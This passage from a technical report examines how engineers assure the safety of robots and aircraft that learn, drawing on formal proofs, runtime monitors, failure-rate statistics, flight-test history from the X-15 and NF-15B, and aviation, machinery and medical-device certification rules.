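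Because measurements are noisy, this guarantee is probabilistic. Engineers set a "safety budget", such as a one in ten million chance of failure per run, and the train uses some of it each time it draws a conclusion from its measurements. Once the budget runs out, the limits stop loosening. The proof also assumes that the engineers have described the unknown correctly. If they treat the brakes as constant and the brakes then overheat, limits based on earlier measurements could be too loose.

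### Repeating the proof after an update

If a robot has a shield or a verified backup, engineers do not usually need a new proof after the robot learns something, because the original proof does not depend on the learned part. They need a new one if they change the brakes, the weight of the robot's arm, or anything else the proof relies on.

Retraining one component may not mean redoing every proof about the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each component a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. A component that measures distance, for example, might guarantee an error of no more than 10 centimetres. If a retrained version still meets that guarantee, the proofs about the rest of the robot remain valid. This could avoid a lot of repeated work, but the paper sets out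 a research agenda and does not measure how much. Showing that a retrained camera system still meets its contract may also be the hardest part.

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents a library of general results about stability and safety, written in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Engineers can reuse these results for different machines, and the computer can repeat some of the checking whenever the system changes.

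In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer designed updates that change the model, the control software and the safety proof together, so that the proof still applies afterwards. This is close to what a learning robot needs when its model turns out to be wrong. But designers must work out the permitted kinds of update beforehand, so the method cannot handle a surprise that none of them fits.

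### AI systems that write proofs

Proofs about moving machines have traditionally needed a lot of expert work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) gave five difficult problems to a system in which the language model GPT-5 proposed proof steps and a separate program, KeYmaera X, checked them. KeYmaera X could not prove any of the five with its own automatic methods, but with the language model it proved them all, each within a budget of $24. One problem concerned a train with air brakes. Another, about the cooling system of a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days.

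In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find barrier functions and similar certificates, and succeeded on 81 of 105 problems. In one case, the model proposed both a controller and a circular boundary that the system should never cross. An automatic solver quickly confirmed three of the four necessary conditions but ran out of time on the last, that motion at the boundary always points inwards. The language model then wrote a Lean proof of that condition, which passed on the third attempt.

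Cao and colleagues checked each certificate against one fixed controller, so none of these problems involved a robot that was learning at the time. Still, a backup controller does not learn, so this is the kind of proof it needs. Because a separate program checks every step, engineers do not have to trust the language model.

AI could therefore remove much of the labour of proving, although this labour was not always large. Feng and colleagues had to prove 32 statements for their shields. Software could prove 27 of them alone or with trivial help, and they estimate that an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Faster proving also makes it more practical to repeat a proof after every change to the machine.

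It helps much less with getting the requirement and the model of the world right. Zheng and colleagues warn that a language model can write a valid formula that leaves out an important exception. A proof checker would not catch the omission, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the formula, not whether the formula is what people wanted. AI systems can suggest missing requirements and better models, but somebody still has to compare them with the real machine and the place where it works.

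### Tests on real machines

Nesti and colleagues tested the pendulum system on real hardware. In the run they describe, somebody pushed the rod hard enough that it began to lose its balance under the neural network's control. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the rod, and the network then took over again.

Their other machine was a wheeled rover that had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two turns. A neural network steered it, using distances from a laser scanner. The monitor used the same scanner and divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone lowered the limit to 1 metre per second. If anything entered the inner zone, the rover stopped and waited for a person to let it continue.

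In a normal run, the rover reached the end without a safety stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres per second. The network had never driven that fast in training, and the rover began to weave. The monitor repeatedly slowed the rover down, and the rover still reached the end without a safety stop.

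These tests show that the switching works on real motors and sensors and, for the pendulum, within the few milliseconds available. They are weaker evidence of how often it works, because the researchers describe individual runs and give no failure rate. The researchers also set the size of the rover's zones by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the floor, and did not prove that the zones were large enough. Both neural networks were trained in simulation and then frozen. This should make no difference to the monitor, but a network that keeps learning could fail in ways that no one has thought to test.

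### Why a safe robot may still fail at its job

A robot that never moves will satisfy almost any rule about speed or distance. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes safety from liveness, which means that the robot eventually achieves what it should. In the paper's example, a car joining a motorway is safest if it waits until no other vehicles are near, but on a busy road it might wait all day. Similarly, a proof that Baxter's arms never move too fast would still hold if Baxter learned to hand its partner the wrong part every time.

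Fulton and Platzer's simulated car had this problem. It never crashed in the accurately modelled world, but from 12,375 of the 12,848 starting positions it braked too much and lost the car it was supposed to follow. It followed properly from only 473, though the unrestricted car did so from just 72. Fulton and Platzer write that their method reduced the number of cases in which the car fell behind, but their table shows far more such cases with the restrictions than without.

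Simulations by Feng and colleagues give a clearer idea of how much excessive caution reduces performance. They compared learners with no shield, a shield with fixed limits, and a shield that adapted to measurements. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Simulated task | Score without a shield | Crashes in training without a shield | Score with fixed limits | Score with adapting limits |
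|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down one hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The robot never crashed with either kind of shield. But with fixed limits it never learned to cross the river, because the shield could not account for where the bridge was. With adapting limits, it learned to switch on its lamp and search along the bank. The limits hindered the robot in these tasks mainly because of uncertainty about its surroundings, which it could reduce by taking measurements.

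The same trade-off applies to real machines. Nesti and colleagues made the zones at the rover's sides smaller than the one in front because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. Too much intervention can also be dangerous. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose safety system braked when the car strayed from its planned path in a tight turn. Another part of the software limited how quickly the car could steer at low speed, so braking made it stray further. The car could end up stuck and stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

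A robot may do better if it learns with its limits in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* used the same safety filter during and after training, so that the robot could learn tactics that did not trigger it. In two simulated tasks in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), learners with a valid filter had no safety violations and scored at least as well as learners using two standard methods. A less accurate filter let some violations through. But how the robot learns from the filter seems to matter. When Fulton and colleagues penalised their *Road Runner* program for every action that the safety rule rejected, it played worse and did not learn to avoid unsafe situations.

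Engineers can also design the monitor to check parts of the job. Most runtime assurance protects the vehicle, whereas *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a check on whether a command would leave the vehicle able to finish its mission. The vehicle must still be able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. This would be useful for a planetary rover, which can fail its mission by stopping too often. Such a check is harder to imagine for Baxter, because the right moment to hand over a part depends on the person waiting for it.

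## What test hours and service records show about machines that adapt

If engineers cannot prove that a robot will do its job, they can run it and count how often it fails. But when the robot learns, many of the hours they record may come from a controller it no longer uses.

### How many hours without a failure are enough

Suppose a machine fails randomly at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If $\lambda = 3/n$, this probability is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Engineers who have seen no failures in $n$ hours can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

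Three thousand hours without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours. A claim of less than one failure per billion hours needs about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single machine 342,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies the same constant-rate model to software such as flight controls. It considers a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be at most one in a billion. If a system only just met that requirement, engineers would wait about ten billion hours, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are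 "relatively modest".

Cars have the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compares self-driving cars with human drivers in the United States, whose crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. If the cars killed people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

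These numbers are so large because deaths are rare. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to compare rates of injuries or crashes. If a warehouse only needs its robots to drop fewer than one box per 1,000 hours, 100 robots can complete the necessary 3,000 hours of testing in 30 hours. Testing is therefore practical for checking ordinary performance, even in robots that change every week, but it is a poor way to rule out rare disasters.

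### What weekly updates do to the evidence

Suppose a fleet of 100 robots works around the clock, and every robot gets the same new version of its controller each Monday. Each version then runs for 16,800 robot-hours. If a version runs all week without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1.8 times per 10,000 robot-hours, or an average of three times a week across the fleet. They get this result only when that version is about to be replaced.

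If they left the controller unchanged for a year instead, a record with no failures would cover 873,600 hours and lower the limit by a factor of 52, to about 3.4 failures per million hours.

Robots that learn separately are harder to assess, because the fleet may contain 100 different controllers. After one week, each has only 168 hours of evidence, which would support a claim of less than one failure per 56 hours. The drone that corrected its network in flight changed too quickly for engineers to collect a useful record for any one set of weights. They could test its learning procedure over many flights, but they would measure only how well it works in the conditions they tried.

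Butler and Finelli noted that a failure rate that changes during a mission requires even more testing, because engineers have to estimate it separately at each time of interest. A learning robot may also change in response to what happens to it, so two robots of the same age can have different failure rates.

### When evidence can carry over to a new version

Engineers can still use some of what they learned before an update. If the fleet runs for a year without a failure while receiving 52 weekly versions, the combined record shows that the average failure rate over the year was probably below 3.4 per million hours. It does not show that every version's rate was that low, because a less reliable version could have run for its week without a failure.

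The result is much stronger if the engineers know that no update made the robots more dangerous. The latest version is then at least as safe as the average of all the versions, so the whole year's record applies to it. But learning can make a robot less safe, so the engineers need a reason to believe that no update did.

If a verified monitor prevents collisions and learning cannot change it, its record may remain relevant when the rest of the controller changes. Engineers still have to check how often the robot relies on it. Suppose the monitor fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the robot needs it once per 100 hours, it fails once per million hours. If the robot learns to drive so fast that it needs the monitor every hour, the rate rises to one failure per 10,000 hours, even though the monitor has not changed.

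Engineers can also begin with a reasoned estimate of how likely an update is to cause harm. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, argues that this is more realistic than treating a car as a complete unknown, because developers take many precautions before letting it on the road. Later work by the same researchers allows for changes in the car or in how people use it. The message warns, though, that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence justified beforehand.

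Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that Monday's update introduced a fault, and that without it the robots would not fail at all. If the fault would cause one failure per 1,000 hours, a week without failures almost rules it out, because the fleet should have failed about 17 times. If it would cause one failure per 100,000 hours, the fleet would have an 85% chance of a week without failures anyway, so the engineers should lower their estimate only from 10% to about 8.6%. For faults that rarely cause failures, most of the engineers' confidence has to come from what they did before the update.

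Butler and Finelli tried to predict a program's reliability by extending the trend in failure rates across its past versions. The rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability required for flight, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. The trend might not continue that far. Such a trend is even less reliable for a learning robot, since new experience may introduce a fault as well as remove one.

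### What simulation adds

Simulators can run faster than real time, and engineers can use them to test situations too dangerous to try with a real machine. If 1,000 computers each simulated a robot at 100 times normal speed, they would complete three billion hours in about 3.4 years. 100,000 computers would take about 12 days. Computing power could therefore make the number of hours manageable, at least for a robot that takes little computation to simulate.

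Simulated hours can be used to estimate a robot's real failure rate only if the simulator produces the same dangers, in the same proportions, as the robot's workplace. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016) makes a similar point about test driving, where the cars have to face "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers they are compared with. A billion simulated hours on dry floors are very weak evidence of how often a robot will fail on wet ones. If the robot learns, the simulator also has to give it realistic experience to learn from, because otherwise the simulated robot could learn something that the real robot never would.

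Simulation is most useful for finding faults and checking responses to known dangers. Engineers have flown adaptive machines since the 1950s, and simulation's record in aviation shows that it can find many faults but miss others.

### The X-15 and its adaptive flight control system

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight, but became effective again as it descended. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error.

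NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised its gain until the aircraft's controls began to oscillate slightly, then tried to hold the gain there. This is rather like raising the line-following robot's $k$ until the robot just starts to zigzag. With this method, engineers did not need to know exactly how the aircraft would respond at every height and speed.

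The danger is that conditions can change faster than the gain. Suppose the strength of the line-follower's steering, $b$, can vary, and each step multiplies the robot's error by $1.2 - bk$, where $k$ is the gain. If $b = 0.1$, a gain of 20 gives a multiplier of −0.8, and the error shrinks. If $b$ rises to 0.15 before the gain comes down, the multiplier becomes −1.8, and the robot swings further off the line with every step.

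The MH-96 was a simple forerunner of today's learning robots. It adjusted a few gains by a fixed rule and did not build skills from one flight to the next. But its behaviour changed during use, and engineers had to judge it from a limited number of flights.

A ground simulator that used the real control hardware revealed several problems before the first flight, in December 1961. Some slack in the controls kept small errors from producing the oscillation that made the system lower its gain. The gain could then drift too high, and a larger disturbance shook the pilot's stick violently. Engineers slowed the actuators, the devices that move the controls, and made the gain fall more quickly.

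The system flew 65 times. NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s for flights outside the atmosphere, partly because it damped unwanted motion earlier during re-entry. But pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed, because the system had spare channels and adjusted its gain to compensate. This is good for control, but it gives the operator less warning that something is wrong.

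On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control had used all their available movement. Neither flight ended in a crash, so a record of crashes alone would have omitted both warnings.

The 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing began producing electrical arcs, which disturbed the aircraft's control and data systems for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and lost the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft. A key instrument was in a mode that pilots seldom used, and the aircraft slowly turned away from its heading while ground controllers told him he was in good shape.

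Three minutes and 54 seconds after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin about half a minute later in an upside-down dive. The adaptive system then began to swing the control surfaces from one limit to the other as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

According to NASA's history, the original accident board emphasised the pilot, concluding that Adams let the aircraft drift off course through distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the untested experiment, the aircraft's design and ground control's failure to warn him or abort the mission. In both accounts, the adaptive system caused the final break-up. Barshi and colleagues add that engineers already knew the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by turning the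 system off when he switched to manual control.

The adaptive system therefore did not start the accident, but it destroyed an aircraft that had come out of its spin. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed aircraft have used adaptive control, so the absence of other fatal accidents does not show that it is safe. Before the crash, the system had completed 64 flights without losing the aircraft. By the $3/n$ rule, that record showed only that the loss rate was probably below about 5% of flights.

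### A neural network that learned while an F-15 was flying

In 2006, NASA used a heavily modified F-15 to test a neural network that learned in flight. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports how the network responded when engineers locked one of the aircraft's two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Pulling back on the stick then produced only half the expected pitch and also made the aircraft roll.

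The network had only 23 adjustable weights. Eighty times a second, it compared the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot's commands should have produced and adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. Engineers limited the size of the weights and set the network to ignore small errors, so that it would not keep learning from noise.

Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easy it was to hold their position precisely. In the table, 1 is the best rating and 10 is the worst. Angles are relative to the stabilator's normal position. With the network on, Pilot B gave separate ratings for pitch and roll.

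| Angle of locked stabilator | Pilot | Rating with network off | Rating with network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

The network often improved the aircraft's response in pitch. In Pilot A's −2° test, it also reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in two of Pilot B's three tests, the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as he tried to correct it, which had not happened in his tests with the network off.

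Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to one weight that fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. Another weight could have corrected this if it had grown large enough, but the network learned only from roll errors above a set threshold. Engineers had chosen the threshold in a simulator, at 120% of the errors they saw during moderately aggressive manoeuvres. In flight, the errors stayed below it even while the aircraft was rocking, so the second weight did not grow.

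The same fault also led to different results with different pilots. The pilots' stick movements affected the errors, which affected what the network learned. The pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating for the 0° failure improved from 5 to 3 without help from the network, probably because he had become used to flying with the failure. With two pilots and few flights, the network's benefit is hard to separate from the benefit of practice. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the system's behaviour "was not always consistent".

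*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how the team checked an improved version of the software. They had a mathematical proof that the aircraft's tracking error and the network's weights would stay within bounds. Such a proof is useful, but an aircraft can rock enough to trouble its pilot while its errors remain bounded. The team also wrote a test for every requirement, ran the software on the real flight hardware with a simulated aircraft, and asked pilots to fly it in the simulator.

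Simulation was especially valuable for testing the safety monitor, because the tests would have been too dangerous in a real aircraft. Engineers made the simulated network command a sudden, sustained pitch upwards. The first monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft was already pitching so fast that it reached about 10.5 g. They then added a monitor that limited how far the network's commands could drift in one direction, and with the same fault the aircraft reached only about 2.3 g. To look for worse cases, they repeated the fault at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 simulations.

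They also fed the pilots' recorded movements into the simulator, and the results closely matched the real flights. However, recorded movements do not change when the simulated aircraft does something unexpected, so this comparison could miss a problem like Pilot B's, where the pilot and the aircraft were responding to each other.

In another simulator test, several of the network's weights kept growing until the test ended. They were still very small, and switching the network off caused only a minor disturbance, but the test was too short to show where they would have stopped on a much longer flight.

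The F-15 programme is good evidence that a neural network can learn safely in a crewed aircraft when engineers limit it, monitor it and can switch it off. Its flights were too few to show how often such a network would cause a serious failure. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports a later test of the network on a different simulated failure, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The evidence therefore covers two kinds of simulated damage, but engineers chose both in advance.

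### Software that changed between flights of the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new control software. In a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme, it flew with agents trained by machine learning, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could turn the agents off but did not need to during the dogfights.

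The agents learned before and between flights, so the X-62A was closer to a robot with frequent updates than to the F-15, whose network learned in the air. The X-62A flights show that a team can revise software quickly and still fly it with people on board, and that agents trained largely in simulation can control a real fighter in close manoeuvres.

The 21 flights provide much less evidence about reliability. Even if they had all used identical software and none had gone wrong, the engineers could have been 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 13% per flight. The software was not identical, so there is even less evidence for any single version. Safety pilots also reduced the risk of each flight, so the results describe a human and an agent together. An uncrewed aircraft with the same agent might have a different record.

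### Robots that improve from their own work

Most recent robots that learn from deployment do simpler jobs, and developers can measure their progress much faster. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a model that controls robot arms and learns from the robots' attempts and from human corrections. The company reported that this training more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failure rate. The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

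Here, too, the learning happened between versions. The robots collected experience, the company trained a new model on it, and the robots then used that model. Engineers could therefore test each new model before anyone depended on it. They had less opportunity to do so with the two fleets in *Learning while Deploying* and *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which received new policies while they worked.

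All three projects provide good evidence that robots can get better at a job by doing it. The improvement on the phone-packaging task, from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2, is much too large to be luck. But the final failure rate is uncertain, because a policy that failed 5% of the time would have about a 6% chance of failing no more than twice in 120 trials. A factory that packed 1,000 phones a day could expect 17 failures a day if the measured rate was accurate, but might get as many as 50.

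Even if nobody was hurt during the roughly 60 robot-hours in *Learning while Deploying*, and the robots had used a single policy throughout, those hours would support only a claim of less than one injury per 20 hours. No employer would accept a robot on that basis, so the case for its safety has to rest on other evidence, such as limits on its speed and force.

Readers can also learn little from the headline results about regressions, meaning tasks that a robot used to do well and now does badly. A neural network can lose old skills when developers train it on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An average score may not reveal this loss. If a robot starts at 80% on ten tasks, then improves to 95% on nine and falls to 40% on the tenth, its average still rises to 89.5%, though a person who relies on it for the tenth task could reasonably say that it had got worse.

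Developers can look for regressions by testing each new version on the old tasks as well. To show with 95% confidence that a skill fails less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 trials without a failure. For a robot with 50 skills, that means 15,000 trials. If each takes a minute, 100 robots could finish in two and a half hours, so a developer could reasonably do this before every weekly update.

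Fleet operators also need to record which version each robot was using when something went wrong. Otherwise, fleet-wide totals could combine a bad version's failures with a good version's successes.

Neither precaution is enough for rare accidents. To show that each of the 50 skills caused an injury less than once in a million attempts, the developer would have to test the same 100 robots continuously for almost three years. With weekly updates, the robots would have received about 150 newer versions by then.

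## How certification rules treat systems that keep learning

Proofs, test hours and monitors all leave gaps, so whoever signs the certificate must decide whether together they are good enough, and may have to defend that decision after an accident. Certification rules are therefore good evidence of what cautious, well-informed people think a developer can show, but weaker evidence of what is possible, since a regulator may leave a technology out because few companies have asked to use it.

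In *Technology Horizons* (2010), Werner Dahm, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, called achieving certifiable trust in autonomous systems the greatest technical barrier to gaining their benefits. He argued that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but could not verify them well enough to certify them. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that commanders and operators lacked trust that autonomous functions would work as intended in every situation. Dahm's "certifiable trust" is mostly what engineers call assurance, while the Board was describing people's attitudes. Dahm and the Board both favoured more autonomy, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

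Regulators deal with systems that keep learning in four main ways. They may require developers to freeze the model, have every update checked, get a range of changes approved in advance, or monitor the system in use and act on what they find. Many rules combine two or more of these.

### Freezing the model in aviation

Civil aviation mostly relies on freezing systems so that they don't learn in operation. The FAA accepts in its 2024 roadmap that it is "not possible to qualify each version" of an AI that does. The network in NASA's F-15 adjusted its weights 80 times a second, so a 20-minute flight could produce 96,000 versions, far too many to approve one by one. This is a practical obstacle, but a single proof can sometimes cover many versions. The FAA wants developers to build assurance into the learning process or the operating environment, but it treats both as research topics and offers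 no accepted method for either.

In July 2024 the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for the most critical frozen models within three to five years. It expected learning AI to stay at a "discovery" stage for more than three years, and called it a lower priority. The lack of a method for learning AI is therefore partly a result of the FAA's priorities.

Even models that no longer learn are hard to certify. Aviation engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a requirement, but they cannot do this with thousands of learned weights. It is also harder to judge how thoroughly a model has been tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers usually measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. A single test can exercise every neuron in a network, so a perfect score is almost no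 evidence of thorough testing.

The FAA has started with modest uses. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The company and the FAA agreed in a formal paper on what evidence would show that the network meets the regulations. The network is at level D on the scale aviation engineers use to grade equipment, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety.

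The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set similar limits in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024. The guidance covers models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them, and it excludes online learning. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning at levels A or B.

An industry standard in preparation takes the same approach. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard, the first issue will cover only models that do not adapt in use, up to level C. The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which leaves no category for a model that was correct at first but has since changed.

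In supervised learning, developers train a model on labelled examples, while in unsupervised learning the model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

| Document | Status | What it covers | Position on learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Version I, July 2024 | Frozen and learning AI | A research topic |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Excluded |
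| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Builds on Issue 02, which excludes it |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposed June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems | Not among the announced additions |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft in autumn 2026 | Supervised learning up to level C | Excluded |

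The standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. By autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a target date of 31 December 2026, with a study of reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

EASA (2026) announced that Issue 03 would address reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Covering this training method does not by itself allow aircraft to keep learning in flight, because a developer can train a controller this way in a simulator, freeze it, and submit the frozen version for approval.

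The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act allows for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. It requires their developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later learning. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to a group of the Act's requirements, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the NPA as the first step in making detailed rules. Issue 02, however, offers aircraft makers no way to get a system approved if it continues to learn after sale.

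Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA as learning from individual projects and EASA as writing general guidance first. Despite these different methods, both agencies begin with frozen models, which is fairly strong evidence that nobody has yet shown regulators a convincing case for learning in flight. The evidence would be stronger if the agencies had worked separately, but both follow the same standards committee and talk to many of the same companies.

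### Ground robots and "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation will apply to factory robots, warehouse robots and many others from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess the safety of most machines themselves, but must use an outside body for a short list of riskier products. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It also includes machines with such systems built in, although the outside body has to assess only those systems.

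A safety function protects people from a risk, so its failure would increase that risk. If a robot arm relies on a camera system to stop it when somebody comes too close, and that system keeps learning, the manufacturer needs an outside assessment. If Baxter learns how long to wait before handing over a part, the manufacturer probably doesn't need one, provided that separate, fixed software limits the speed and force of the robot's arms. Manufacturers can therefore avoid the assessment by keeping learning out of the safety functions, as engineers do when they put a verified monitor around a learned controller.

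The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", which has led to a dispute about frozen models. On the narrow reading, a model is self-evolving only if it changes after the machine goes on sale, so a frozen camera system that detects people would stay off the list. On the broad reading, the model evolved during training, so the manufacturer needs an outside assessment even if the model never changes again.

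The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, and it also fits the drafting history. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to list all software that ensures safety functions, including AI systems, and legislators later replaced this with the narrower phrase. But there is also a good argument for the broad reading. Lawmakers called for outside assessment partly because such systems depend on data and are hard to understand, and both are true of a frozen neural network. A robot that keeps learning how to detect people is on the list under either reading.

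How the disputed phrase is interpreted can also give a manufacturer a second set of duties, under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk if a listed product law, such as the one on machinery, requires an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to simplify how the Act applies, so manufacturers have had to plan while the rules were changing.

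### Checking every update

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires developers to retest a system if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The new tests must show that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force in early 2026.

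This can work for a weapon that receives a new model every few months. It is hard to apply to a weapon that learns during a mission, because the weapon might have to stop for tests whenever it learned something. A developer would probably either freeze the model or try to show that learning could not alter any operating state that matters. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a military robot that learns a better way to carry supplies.

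The FAA's requirement to check every new version works only if the checks keep up with the updates. If a developer releases a version every week and each check takes two weeks, 26 versions will be waiting by the end of a year. The developer can release updates less often, combine several into one version or find a quicker check.

Checking small changes less thoroughly than large ones can save time, and the FAA wants methods that are proportionate in this sense. But it is hard to know which changes will have small effects. The line-following robot's error still shrinks at every step when $k$ moves from 1.0 to 1.5, but a change one-fifth as large, from 2.15 to 2.25, makes the error start to grow. Engineers can see this danger in a controller with one adjustable number, but it is much harder to see in a network with thousands.

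A robot's safety depends on more than its model, so the robot can also need a new check when the model has not changed. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, engineers who change the computer that runs an approved model must work out which evidence the change affects.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what benefits and risks they bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

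The FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people make. It also allows for devices that change differently at different sites, such as one that adapts to a single hospital. A device like this is closer to a learning robot than anything in the aviation guidance, but its manufacturer still has to convince the FDA that the plan for changing it is safe.

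In such a plan for the line-following robot, the developer could name $k$ as the only number that may change, promise to keep it between 0.4 and 2.0, and attach the proof that the error then shrinks by at least 20% at every step. For Sally's care robot, the plan might let the robot learn which song to play and when to give a reminder, but not how much medicine to hand her.

A developer can rarely describe safe changes to a large neural network so neatly, so the plan has to rely more on a test that each new version must pass. With repeated testing, the chance of missing a harmful update accumulates. Suppose a robot gets an update every week, one update in ten is harmful, and the test misses 5% of the harmful ones. The chance that a harmful update gets through is 0.5% in any given week, but the chance that at least one gets through over a year is about 23%.

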